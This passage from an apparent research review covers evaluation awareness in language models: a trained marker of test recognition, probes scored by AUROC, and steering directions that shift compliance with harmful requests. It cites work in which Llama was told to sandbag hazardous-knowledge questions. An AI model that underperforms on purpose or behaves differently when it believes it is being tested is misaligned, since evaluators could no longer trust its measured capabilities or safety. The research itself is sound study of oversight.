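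Every prompt in HarmBench comes from a test, but the model marked only 5% of its answers to them. When told it was being evaluated, it marked 94.3%. If the marker accurately indicates when the model recognises a test, a probe that classified every HarmBench prompt as a test would match the dataset label but be wrong about the model's recognition 95% of the time.

The marker is an imperfect label. Its training examples included the marker with benchmark questions but not with real user prompts, which could have taught the model to rely partly on format. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the marker rarely appeared even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated.

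Donnelly and colleagues used the marker to check ten probes on four sets of prompts. Four of the probes, directions built by contrasting test prompts with ordinary ones, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. The best of the ten reached 0.661. One direction scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the first word of those prompts alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The researchers built the probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests, so the low scores may understate the probes' accuracy.

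Adding that direction to the model's activations raised the marker's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, although the direction's scores on the other three sets of prompts were near chance. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in models without special training. Their probe scores barely correlated with how clearly six models wrote about being tested, but adding the probe's direction increased such statements in the models they steered. The weak correlation is partly unsurprising, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. But a model may not normally rely on a direction, even if adding it changes the model's behaviour.

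It is also hard to interpret a result where adding a probe's direction fails to change behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, and they suspect that the model did not use the representation they probed to underperform. But the model had been told to do badly, so it may not have needed to recognise a test.

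Nayan and colleagues found that adding a test direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed how often it complied with harmful requests, while random vectors of the same size did not. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that such a direction may overlap with one that controls refusal, and so change safety behaviour without affecting recognition of a test. Nayan's own results give some reason to suspect this. Steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it comply more often, but telling models that a grader would assess their answers made them comply less often, by an average of 4.8 percentage points across 35 models. If the vector had made Llama treat the prompts as a test, we would expect it to lower compliance too, unless Llama is an exception to that average.
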